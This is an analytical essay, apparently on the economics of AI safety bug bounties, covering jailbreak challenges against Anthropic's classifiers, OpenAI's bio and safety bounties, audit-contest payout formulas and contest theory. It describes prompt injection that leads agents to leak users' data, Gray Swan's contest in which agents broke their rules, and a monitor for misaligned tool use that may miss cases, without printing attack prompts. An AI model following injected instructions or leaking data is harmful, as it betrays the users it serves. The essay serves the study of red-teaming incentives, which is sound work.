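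The spread of payments was very different. In the February challenge, about 99% of participants earned nothing. If the two extra prizes were equal, the standard deviation of the payments was about $1,500, more than nine times the average. Anthropic hasn't published individual payments for 2024, but more than 30 reports answered at least one question and so had some claim to a reward. A researcher who needed a reasonable chance of being paid would have strongly preferred the 2024 terms.

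The gap was wider before the February results came out, because nobody could count on the extra $25,000. The announced prizes alone came to about $8 an hour. The odds of winning were probably also worse than four in 339, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question and so seems to leave out anyone who failed it.

Some participants started work two days before Anthropic announced a prize, so interest or reputation must have attracted them. All four successes came after the announcement, so the money may have persuaded the best participants to persist. But it may also just take about six days to get through eight questions. It's impossible to tell which explanation is right without a similar challenge that offered no prize.

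The race for first place also increased the risk that a grading failure would change who won an award. The automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% for the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had worked properly. Most people ran the grader again, but a short delay could cost someone $10,000 if a rival finished first.

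### Steeper rewards in the later rounds

Anthropic then returned to invited researchers and graded payments. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a higher maximum of $25,000 for a round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that ended on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved participants to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

Researchers found universal jailbreaks at this stage. Cunningham and colleagues class a finding as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions at the half-detail threshold. Researchers made 13 such findings against a version of the older classifiers, and four of these got answers to all eight questions. The researchers reported that those four took an average of 27 hours to find. They made two high-risk findings against a redesigned classifier, one of which got answers to all eight questions and took 100 hours.

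For the next two systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and paid less for methods that answered fewer questions. They also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional "strong pass", an answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. If the multipliers compound, eight strong passes raise the payment by about 48%.

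The multiplier gives researchers a reason to improve an answer that has already passed, but it depends on the same kind of rubric. In the 2024 round, one answer that Sharma and colleagues judged much less useful than an unguarded model's answer scored 8 points out of 12, while the unguarded model's answer scored 10. By the rubric's measure, the first answer had 80% of the second's detail, so it would have earned the bonus unless the grading had improved.

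Anthropic hasn't published the new amounts for partial success, but an invented example shows how a steeper scale affects variance. Suppose a researcher has an 80% chance of earning nothing, a 19% chance of answering four questions out of eight and a 1% chance of answering all eight. On a proportional scale with a $25,000 maximum, four answers pay $12,500. The expected payment is

0.19 × $12,500 + 0.01 × $25,000 = $2,625

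and the standard deviation is about $5,400. Now raise the maximum to $35,000 and cut the payment for four answers to $5,000:

0.19 × $5,000 + 0.01 × $35,000 = $1,300

This researcher gets half as much on average. The standard deviation falls to about $3,900, because the partial payments that produced most of the spread are smaller, but it rises from about 2.1 to 3 times the expected payment.

An extra $10,000 adds only $100 to the expected payment of a researcher with a 1% chance of winning it. Restoring that researcher's expected payment to $2,625 would require a maximum of $167,500, and the standard deviation would then be about $16,700. If the chance of answering four questions stays at 19%, only a researcher with more than about a 14% chance of answering all eight gains on average from the steeper scale. Anthropic may want that result, since it favours specialists over people who collect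 partial rewards, but it could also drive off people who would have become specialists.

A steep payout scale can also delay reports. A researcher whose method works on five questions has more reason to keep developing it in private than to submit it, and meanwhile the sponsor doesn't know about the weakness.

Researchers made five high-risk findings against the first system tested under the new scale, none of which matched an unguarded model's detail on all eight questions. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts against the final system, they made one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours, and found no universal jailbreak. These results don't isolate the effect of the reward scale, because Cunningham and colleagues also changed the classifiers, replaced half the questions, gave participants free access to the model, and let them study earlier questions with their rubrics.

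### What a round without a winner shows

Anthropic presents the absence of a universal jailbreak as a crucial sign that the final system is robust. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard people searched for one, which depends on the size of the prize.

Suppose that researchers find a universal jailbreak once in every h hours of searching, on average. If every hour is equally productive, the chance that nobody finds one in T hours is e^(−T/h). For the 1,736 hours spent on the final system, this gives:

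| Average hours to find one | Chance of no winner | $35,000 divided by the hours |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.7% | $100 an hour |
| 580 | 5% | $60 an hour |
| 1,736 | 37% | $20 an hour |
| 5,000 | 71% | $7 an hour |

The round is good evidence that a few hundred hours of similar work would not have produced a universal jailbreak, but weak evidence about whether thousands of hours would. Finding out would require a larger prize. With a $35,000 prize, someone who values their time at $100 an hour has no financial reason to look for a jailbreak that takes more than 350 hours on average. Partial rewards raise that limit somewhat, and risk aversion lowers it. A government or a criminal group might gain far more than $35,000 from success and would keep searching long after a bounty hunter had stopped.

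The calculation treats all hours as equal, which they aren't. A hundred people who each try for ten hours may never get as far as one expert does in a thousand. In 2024 the average active participant spent about 26 hours, and in the February challenge about 11. The universal jailbreaks that researchers found in mid-2025 took 27 hours on average against one system and 100 against another, so many earlier participants probably gave up too soon. But those were different systems, and the average includes a few people who worked much longer.

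Cunningham and colleagues report direct evidence of this limit in a footnote. For the first system under the steeper scale, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that matched an unguarded model's detail on every question. But expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a sponsor relying on the bounty alone would have overestimated the system's security.

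The value of a failed search for jailbreaks also depends on how much ordinary traffic the defence refuses. The 2024 classifiers resisted 4,720 hours of attack but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used them in its product. The final system refused only 0.05%, so its 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak may be more useful evidence, even though far less work went into the search.

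### Terms and changes in 2026

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, keeps the $35,000 maximum for each novel universal jailbreak. Payments follow a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the jailbroken model's answers are. The programme now runs continuously and covers only questions about biological threats. Accepted applicants see the questions after they join and get free access to the latest model and classifiers, which lowers the cost of searching for jailbreaks.

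Researchers still bear most of the award risk. Anthropic alone decides what counts, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they took part, but they may not describe a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. If Anthropic rejects a report, its author can't publish the details and let others judge.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model with classifiers that also cover cyberattacks. Anthropic said at the launch that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. By the same formula, that is strong evidence only against jailbreaks that take less than about 330 hours to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief trial. After the launch, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken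 Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed this, saying that some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only general, public information.

The most disruptive finding of the summer wasn't universal either. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and its sister model for all users until the controls were lifted on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreaks reported up to then minor and says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A reward scale based on breadth would pay little for such a finding, even though this one led to the suspension of both models.

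Anthropic has since opened a separate HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, without announcing reward amounts. It has also drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Staff may raise the resulting level but not lower it. If Anthropic tied payments to the scale, that rule would protect researchers from having their findings downgraded after scoring.

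The last of the four scores would make a poor basis for payment, however. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but paying by it would give the smallest rewards to the researchers who had searched longest and kept their findings confidential.

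## OpenAI's safety bounties and failures that happen only sometimes

OpenAI also pays for universal jailbreaks, but for the first year it offered the main reward only to whoever found one first. It runs a public bounty for other harmful behaviour by its products, including when an attacker hijacks an AI agent. A hijack qualifies only if it works at least half the time, but many dangerous AI failures happen far less often.

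### The biology bounties

The first round opened in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that acts on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions it should refuse, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI might also pay smaller awards for partial success "at our discretion". In September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same rewards, but the prompt also had to avoid triggering the company's moderation.

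OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), announced in April, kept the $25,000 prize for the first success but reduced the number of questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. Testing was due to run from 28 April to 27 July, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, added GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000 for both models.

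Researchers must apply to take part and sign a non-disclosure agreement. None of these announcements names a winner or gives the amount OpenAI has paid, so an outsider can't tell whether nobody has succeeded or a winner has had to keep quiet. The July terms don't name any model after GPT-5.6. OpenAI promised to tell participating researchers about later changes in scope, so the public may not learn whether the bounty covers GPT-6 Astra, the much more capable model it released in September 2026.

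### What "first" and "at our discretion" cost a researcher

Suppose 20 people enter a round and each has an independent 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If OpenAI paid every finder $25,000, each person's expected payment would be $1,250. If it pays only the first, the chance that anyone wins is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Each entrant has a one-in-20 share of that chance, or 3.2%, and the expected payment falls to about $800.

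The rule also creates award risk. In this example, someone who has found a working jailbreak still faces a 36% chance that another entrant found one first, or 80% with 100 entrants. Because participants can't discuss their findings, they may keep searching after someone else has won the prize unless OpenAI tells them.

Paying only the first finder caps OpenAI's cost and gives researchers a reason to report a jailbreak as soon as it works, whereas a steep graded scale like Anthropic's can reward them for holding on to it. But a second jailbreak may exploit a different weakness, and its finder has no promise of payment. In its July announcement, OpenAI dropped the word "first" but did not promise to pay later finders. The expected payment in the example is about $1,600 if OpenAI still pays only one finder and $2,500 if it now pays all of them.

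A researcher who gets four answers out of five can't know how likely a discretionary award is or how large it would be, so many will probably count it as zero when deciding whether to enter. OpenAI could fix this cheaply by publishing a minimum payment for each number of answers. Risk aversion alone matters little for sums this small. An even chance of $5,000 is worth about $2,470 to someone with $100,000 of other income, almost the same as its $2,500 average.

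A lone researcher also has to find something that OpenAI's other testers missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private firms with special access, including feedback on which safeguard had blocked an attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. One part of OpenAI's automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. Even at an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost four times the $50,000 reward. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist, but it expects finding them to take considerable time and effort.

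### The public safety bounty

OpenAI refused for years to pay for most problems with its models' behaviour. When it launched its security bounty in 2023, it said that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A 2024 version of OpenAI's rules offered no money for them, apart from rare awards for academic research.

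OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. The programme covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to private rounds like those for biology. The top reward at launch was $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps to fix it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI's security bounty paid up to $100,000 at the time.

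The 50% rule applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The agent may then follow them and send the attacker the user's private data. OpenAI requires that the attack work at least 50% of the time. For other harmful actions by an agent, OpenAI asks for "plausible and material harm", and the announcement gives no percentage.

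### A failure in one run out of 1,000

Suppose that an agent leaks private data in one out of every 1,000 runs in which it reads a certain page. If p is the failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing one,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

To be fairly sure of seeing a rare failure at least once, a researcher needs about 3/p runs, where p is the probability of failure in each run. For an agent that leaks data once in 1,000 runs, that is about 3,000 runs. If OpenAI's customers put the agent through ten million such runs, it will leak data about 10,000 times, even though its failure rate is 500 times too low to meet the 50% rule.

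Seeing the failure once is weak evidence of how common it is. One failure in 3,000 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about one in 540 to one in 120,000. To measure the rate to within 20%, a researcher needs about 96 failures, which would take about 96,000 runs if the true rate is one in 1,000. At an assumed ten cents a run, the 3,000 runs that produce the first sighting cost $300, while measuring the rate costs $9,600, more than the programme's top reward at launch.

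In OpenAI's automated test of prompt injections, which hide instructions in outside content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% before. The average attack therefore worked about once in 480 attempts. Some attacks may work much more often than others, but if each counts equally in the average, at most 0.42% of them can have worked half the time or more, compared with about 7.5% for the earlier result. So as models improve, the 50% rule is likely to exclude more of the attacks that still work, even though an attacker who can plant text where millions of agents will read it doesn't need a high success rate.

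### Why a triage team wants a threshold

OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain the choice of 50%, but having some threshold means triage takes much less computing. An attack that works half the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, so a triager who sees five unsuccessful attempts can be fairly confident in rejecting the report. It takes about 3,000 runs to reject, with similar confidence, a claim that an attack works once in 1,000 attempts. If most incoming reports are wrong, as they are in many bounty programmes, the company would use most of that computing on false claims.

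A researcher can also mislead the company without meaning to. Someone who tries 1,000 prompts a few times each will probably see a strange result somewhere, and may report only that one. OpenAI's rules require the researcher to show that a failure is not "a one-off fluke". Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that when OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026, it said a reliable demonstration also helps engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker can exploit it and judge its impact. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, even checking that a fix has worked takes thousands of runs.

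These are good reasons to ask for evidence, but they don't justify treating reliability as a measure of harm. A company could instead pay in proportion to expected harm:

payment = k × N × p × h

Here N is the number of runs exposed to the flaw, p is the failure rate, h is the harm in dollars from each failure, and k is the share of the harm that the company is willing to pay. The following invented examples set k at 1% and the cost of a test run at ten cents.

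| Flaw | Failure rate | Runs exposed | Harm per failure | Total harm | Payment | Cost of a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack of a little-used tool | 60% | 1,000 | $50 | $30,000 | $300 | under $1 |
| Leak in a popular agent | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | $50 | $500,000 | $5,000 | $300 |
| Rare but severe action | 1 in 1 million | 10 million | $100,000 | $1 million | $10,000 | $300,000 |

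Only the hijack meets a 50% rule, although it does the least harm. Paying by harm makes the popular agent's leak worth looking for, but not the severe action, because nobody will spend $300,000 on testing for a $10,000 payment. The company is better placed to find the severe action because its customers generate the ten million runs anyway. OpenAI already monitors GPT-6 Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, though it acknowledges that the monitor may miss some.

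Paying by harm would also increase award risk, because researchers could neither predict the payment nor check it. Only the company knows N, and h is largely a matter of judgement. A more practical compromise would be for the company to publish reproducibility thresholds that fall as severity rises. Researchers would submit logs of every run, including those where nothing went wrong, and the company would repeat a sample of the runs.

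OpenAI's security programme offers a milder version of this idea. It now adds a 15% bonus for a reproducible demonstration, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. A less reliable attack can still earn the base amount. OpenAI also applied the new reward ranges to reports awaiting payment and promised to top up bounties from the previous 30 days. Without such top-ups, researchers who expect rewards to rise might hold back their findings.

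### Criticism of scope, payouts and secrecy

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the safety bounties of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all too narrow. It objects most strongly to OpenAI's 50% rule, arguing that a flaw can do great damage even if it works only once. This argument is most convincing when an attacker can keep trying. A method that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, although an amateur asking about weapons may not recognise which answer is correct.

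The post applies the 50% rule to every report, but OpenAI's announcement states it only for prompt injection and data theft. The post also quotes a rule that OpenAI will accept "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". A researcher with a severe but unreliable hijack therefore can't be sure which standard OpenAI will apply.

OpenAI's public programme began in March 2026. The post says OpenAI had rewarded only six reports, with an average payout of $250 over the latest three months, but it counts from July 2025, when the first biology bounty opened. The post probably dates from between late April and early July 2026, because it describes the GPT-5.5 biology round at its old $25,000 reward. If so, OpenAI made the six awards in at most three and a half months, which is still few but much less damning than six in a year.

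The payout figure is plausible. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found two awards averaging $500 within days of the launch. At least one of them must have exceeded the $250 minimum, so it must have dropped out of the three-month window for the average to be $250. If the other four awards were for $250 each, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total. Its security bounty also makes small payouts. Quinn gives a recent average of $590.95 for that programme, which had by then rewarded 417 bugs.

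The post's author thinks there have been so few awards most likely because OpenAI's systems are mostly robust. Low awareness of the programme or overly strict grading could also explain the small number, and outsiders can't tell which because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts or rejects. The author suggests publishing real examples of accepted and rejected submissions, with the amounts and reasons, which would lower award risk at little cost. Two of the post's complaints about the biology bounty, its three-month limit and its restriction to GPT-5.5, no longer apply.

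### An earlier set of designs

The research organisation Rethink Priorities had considered many of these choices in the first half of 2023. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* proposes three kinds of programme and ties the size of the prize to how precisely the organiser can define success:

- An independent organisation or a government sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and members of the public try to show that a model exceeds them. Prizes could reach $1 million because few entries would qualify.
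- An AI company invites reports of many kinds from the public and a panel of experts picks the winners. Prizes stay below about $10,000, since broad criteria could otherwise become very expensive.
- A company gives trusted researchers extra access to a private system, with prizes of up to $100,000.

OpenAI's public safety bounty resembles the panel model in its broad scope and modest rewards, and its biology bounty is closest to the trusted-researcher model. Neither resembles the capability-threshold model, which the report considers the most promising. A capability threshold would suit rare behaviour well, because one verified demonstration can show that an AI model is able to do something dangerous, even if it rarely does.

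The report also describes OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credit for using OpenAI's models. An entrant's average chance of winning was 1.3%. One researcher thought OpenAI learned nothing important from the entries, and would ask each future entrant for a portfolio of examples of the same problem. This would also help with rare failures, since 20 related examples are much harder to dismiss as chance than one.

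Rethink Priorities warned that private bounties could hide evidence of danger from the public, because people who would have posted a jailbreak online might sell it to the company under a confidentiality agreement. It recommended publishing every submission that judges consider safe to publish and explaining any decision to withhold one. Publishing a working biology jailbreak would be reckless, but OpenAI could safely publish the number of entrants, valid findings and payments in each round.

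### What other companies pay for

A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no such bounty at xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. Meta paid only for reports of privacy and security problems, such as ways to extract a model's training data. Google paid for reports of some kinds of abuse of its AI products, including prompt attacks and model theft, but not jailbreaks. The Effective Altruism Forum post puts Google's top reward for an AI flaw at $20,000.

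| Company | Universal jailbreak for biology | Hijacked AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50,000, invited researchers only | up to $7,500 at launch, open to the public |
| Anthropic | up to $35,000, accepted applicants only | outside its model safety bounty |
| Google | no reward | up to $20,000 |

OpenAI's public programme and Google both pay mainly for reports about what an AI system does and exclude most reports about what it can be made to say. OpenAI's 2023 objection may explain this, since engineers can block a particular action more easily than they can stop a model from ever giving a certain kind of answer.

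## Shared prize pools in code audits and AI red-teaming contests

The bounties described so far set a price for each finding, so the sponsor's total bill is open-ended. In an audit contest, the sponsor puts up a fixed prize pool, researchers examine the same code for a set period, and those who report valid flaws divide the money. The format developed around smart contracts, the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, where one mistake can cost millions once the code is running.

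Sherlock, one of the main contest platforms, suggests that a contest run for about three days for 500 lines of code and 38 days for 6,000. Judges reject invalid reports, group duplicates and decide how severe each flaw is. Unlike in most bug bounties, someone who reports the same flaw as another person still gets a share of the prize pool.

### How researchers divide a fixed pool

Each finder of a flaw earns points that depend on its severity and on n, the number of people who reported it:

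points = s × 0.9^(n−1) / n

On Cantina, another platform, s is 10 for a high-severity flaw and 3 for a medium one. Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* has the same formula with values of 5 and 1. The platform pays each researcher a share of the pool equal to their share of the total points.

Suppose a $100,000 contest on Cantina turns up only two flaws. One person finds a critical flaw, and ten people find a medium one. Cantina has no separate critical grade, so the critical flaw counts as high.

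| | Points | Share of pool | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder of the critical flaw | 10 | 89.6% | $89,588 |
| Each finder of the medium flaw | 0.116 | 1.04% | $1,041 |
| All ten finders of the medium flaw | 1.162 | 10.4% | $10,412 |

If only one person had found the medium flaw, they would have earned about $23,100. The formula therefore gives researchers an incentive to look where others aren't.

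Cantina's documentation doesn't match its own examples. One page prints a formula that divides the points by 1 + 0.8(n − 1), while another prints only 0.9^(n−1). In both pages' examples, three finders of a high-severity flaw get 2.7 points each, which fits the formula above but neither of the printed ones. Under the first printed formula, the critical flaw in the example would earn about $73,200, a difference of more than $16,000 for its finder.

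The discount for duplicates is meant to stop people from entering one finding through several accounts. It works when nobody else has found the flaw, because using a second account cuts the total from 100% to 90% of the full points. But Electisec, an audit firm, points out that it doesn't always work. If nine others have found the flaw, an honest tenth finder gets 3.9% of the full points, and one who enters it twice gets 6.3%. Even with one other finder, cheating raises the total from 45% to 54%. Sherlock also withholds payment until an account has two valid findings and at least a fifth of its reports are valid, which makes extra accounts harder to use.

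A contest's shared pool spreads risk much less than splitting all winnings, as the ten researchers in the first section's example do, because a contest pays only people who found something. If 200 people had entered the Cantina example, 189 would have earned nothing, and the standard deviation would have been about $6,300 against an average of $500. Real contests are similarly uneven. Runtime Verification (2024), which competes with the contest platforms, reports that one researcher took more than $500,000 from a $1.1 million pool. Optimism's *Upgrade #1: Bedrock Protocol Upgrade* reports that 333 people signed up for a $720,000 Sherlock contest for the Optimism network, but only 60 submitted anything.

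Sherlock reduced this risk for one person per contest. It paid a lead researcher a fixed $7,500 to $12,500 a week, depending on rank, plus any winnings. A lead who finished outside the top ten lost a quarter of the fixed pay, so leads still had a reason to search.

AI has made duplicate findings more common and reduced the payout for each. If 20 AI tools find the same flaw, each earns 0.7% of what a lone finder would. Code4rena, which popularised audit contests, announced on 13 May 2026 that it was shutting down, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown*. In August, Sherlock launched a review format that combines AI tools with human researchers and said it would run alongside contests. By October, Sherlock's documentation listed audit contests as "deprecated" and replaced by the new format. The first review in that format still had a guaranteed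 pool of more than $100,000 and produced 217 valid findings.

### When only minor flaws turn up

A fixed pool pays the same total whether the findings are catastrophic or trivial. If nobody had found the critical flaw in the Cantina example, the ten finders of the medium flaw would have received $10,000 each instead of $1,041, even though the contest would have failed at its main purpose. A fixed pool also gives researchers a financial reason to want judges to reject other people's serious findings.

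Contests fail to find a serious flaw often enough to matter to sponsors. Immunefi, which sells these contests, says that 71% of them find at least one, so about three in ten find none. It reports an average of 6.2 serious flaws per contest but a median of only two, so a few very productive contests raise the average.

Platforms have dealt with this in different ways:

- In a 2024 contest, Immunefi's *Audit Comp* guaranteed $30,000 to participants even if they found no valid flaws. The sponsor bore all the risk of paying for an unproductive search.
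- Code4rena refunded 96% of the pool if nobody found a high or medium flaw and kept 4% for good reports on lesser problems, according to its owner, Zellic. On a $100,000 pool, researchers would have shared $4,000.
- HackenProof divides the pool by severity in advance, with 40% for critical flaws, 30% for high and 15% for medium. Medium flaws can't absorb the money meant for critical ones.

In September 2025, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, ran a four-week contest to find flaws in an upgrade called Fusaka. The size of the prize pool depended on the most severe flaw anyone found. Under the rules in the foundation's *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition*, one valid low-severity flaw released $50,000, a medium one $200,000, a high one $500,000 and a critical one the full $2 million advertised in the foundation's *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!* (2025).

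Sherlock reports that more than 510 people took part. They found four high-severity flaws, two medium and eight low, but no critical ones, so the pool was $500,000, or roughly $980 per participant. The rules gave 30 points for a critical flaw, 10 for a high one, 5 for a medium and 2 for a low, and reserved $25,000 for suggestions that weren't security flaws. The table compares this pool with a fixed one of $475,000, assuming that suggestions used up the whole reserve, each flaw had one finder and nobody earned a bonus for reporting early.

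| What researchers find | One low flaw earns, Fusaka rules | One low flaw earns, fixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Eight low flaws only | $3,125 | $59,375 |
| The actual findings | $14,394 | $14,394 |
| The actual findings and one critical flaw | $41,146 | $9,896 |

Under Fusaka's rules, a researcher with a minor finding benefits when somebody else finds a critical flaw. The critical flaw would have added $1.5 million to the pool. Its finder would have received about $617,000, much more than the $250,000 maximum in Ethereum's ordinary bug bounty, but most of the added money would have gone to the other finders.

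A pool like this moves the risk that a contest finds little from the sponsor to the researchers. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the worst finding will be critical, a 20% chance of high, 30% of medium, 38% of low and 10% of nothing. The sponsor's expected payout is $219,000. A guaranteed pool of that size would cost the same on average, but the conditional pool gives researchers a 48% chance of sharing $50,000 or less. The sponsor pays the most when the contest finds the most serious problems, which is easier to justify to its funders.

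The conditional offer is less credible, though, when the sponsor has already checked its code thoroughly, because the sponsor can advertise $2 million knowing it will almost certainly pay far less. The Ethereum Foundation had reviewed Fusaka extensively before the contest, so an experienced researcher would have given the top figure little weight.

Award risk is also higher, because one decision about severity can change everybody's payment. Grading a flaw as high instead of critical would have saved the sponsor $1.5 million, and the Ethereum Foundation had the final word on grading. The foundation did leave less room for dispute by tying severity to the share of the network an attack could affect. Computers on Ethereum run different software, and a bug that let one message crash every copy of a program would count as high in Lighthouse, which had 42% of its part of the network, but medium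 in Prysm, whose 31% fell just short of the 33% threshold. Researchers could see these shares in advance and use them to choose a target.

A contest can also fail to attract entries because the chance of being paid is too uncertain. In September 2016, Google announced the Project Zero Prize, which offered a first prize of $200,000 for hacking an Android phone remotely. Silvanovich (2017) reports that it received no valid entries, though some teams had told Google they were working on one. Silvanovich suspects that one reason was difficulty, since bugs that need no action by the phone's owner are rare. The Fusaka contest also paid for lesser flaws, so researchers could earn something while looking for a critical one.

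### A contest with 60,000 successful attacks

In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a roughly month-long contest in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing private data. Leaderboards ranked participants by how many targets they broke, and prizes totalled $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke the rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

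The prizes averaged about $86 for each of the nearly 2,000 participants and less than $3 per successful attack. In Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, by contrast, only four teams got through every level. Gray Swan's sponsors were paying for a large and varied collection of attacks, not to find out whether failures existed, and a single prize for the first success would not have produced that collection.

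### One prize or several

*Optimal Design of Crowdsourcing Contests* (Archak and Sundararajan, 2009) examines how a sponsor should divide a fixed prize budget. In its model, many people enter, each knows their own ability, and everyone spends effort whether or not they win. The sponsor ranks the entries by quality and benefits from the best few.

If entrants care only about their average winnings, the sponsor should put the whole budget into first prize, even if it wants several good entries. The most able entrants compete mainly with each other, so a large first prize makes all of them work harder, including those who end up losing. A second prize reduces what they lose by not coming first, and money spent further down the ranking goes to people whose work the sponsor values less.

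If entrants are risk-averse enough, the result can reverse, and the sponsor may do best by offering more prizes than the number of entries it wants. The extra prizes work as insurance. A strong entrant who might narrowly lose to several others will put in more effort if a narrow loss still pays something.

The Gray Swan figures illustrate the size of this effect if we assume 2,000 equally skilled entrants, each with $100,000 of other income and logarithmic utility. A single prize of $171,800 gives each entrant an expected payment of $86 but a certainty equivalent of only about $50. Splitting the same money into a hundred prizes of $1,718 raises the certainty equivalent to about $85. Splitting it further would add almost nothing, because the remaining risk is already small. This calculation ignores differences in skill, which make a single prize attractive in Archak and Sundararajan's model.

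Audit contests fall somewhere between the two designs. Everyone with a valid finding gets paid, but a researcher who alone finds a serious flaw can take nearly the whole pool, as in the Cantina example. The number of prizes therefore depends on which flaws the code contains, and researchers don't know that when they decide whether to enter. Archak and Sundararajan also assume that more effort reliably produces a better entry, but someone searching code with no critical flaw can't find one however hard they work.

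### Why silence discourages people

*Contests for Experimentation* (2017), by Halac, Kartik and Liu, examines that possibility. In their model, nobody knows whether success is possible, and searching without success makes everyone more pessimistic. The organiser needs only one success and has a fixed prize. Researchers are equally able and indifferent to risk, and nobody can observe how hard the others work. The organiser chooses how to share the prize and whether to announce successes.

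Suppose there is a 50% chance that a piece of software contains a critical flaw. If it does, a researcher finds it at a rate λ of 0.1 per week, or about once in ten weeks on average. The prize w is $50,000, and a week of searching costs c, or $1,000. If the organiser announces the first success immediately and gives that person the whole prize, everybody knows that silence means nobody has found anything. After A weeks of fruitless work by all researchers combined, the probability that the flaw exists has fallen from p₀ to

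p = p₀e^(−λA) / (p₀e^(−λA) + 1 − p₀)

Researchers keep going while p × λ × w is at least c. They stop when p falls to 20%, after 13.9 weeks of combined work. If the flaw exists, they have a 75% chance of having found it by then. Adding researchers doesn't raise that chance, because p still falls to 20% after the same amount of combined work. Ten people would each stop after about 1.4 weeks.

Now suppose the organiser keeps successes secret until the end and splits the prize equally among everyone who succeeded. After 1.4 weeks, each of the ten knows only that their own search has failed, so they still put the probability at about 47%. They expect to share the prize, but another week's search is still worth about $1,350, which is more than it costs. They each continue for about 2.2 weeks.

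| Rules, with ten researchers | Combined search if nobody succeeds | Chance of finding an existing flaw |
|---|---|---|
| First finder takes all, announced at once | 13.9 weeks | 75% |
| First finder takes all, kept secret | 9.6 weeks | 62% |
| All finders share equally, kept secret | 22.1 weeks | 89% |

The organiser has to adopt secrecy and prize sharing together. Halac, Kartik and Liu prove that either change alone does worse than announcing the first success and giving its finder the whole prize. If the organiser keeps successes secret but doesn't share the prize, a researcher may be working for a prize that somebody else has already won. If the organiser shares the prize but still announces successes, everyone learns from the first one that the flaw exists, and they rush to find it too and claim a share. Researchers anticipate this, so they have less reason to search before anyone has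 succeeded.

Hiding successes helps most when people doubt that success is possible. If researchers were 90% sure that the flaw existed and the prize were only $20,000, they would have an 89% chance of finding it under the public prize but only a 77% chance under the hidden, shared one. This is because hearing of no successes would discourage them less, while sharing would still reduce each person's reward. Gray Swan's contest was an extreme case, because successful attacks were plentiful and its organisers had little discouraging news to hide.

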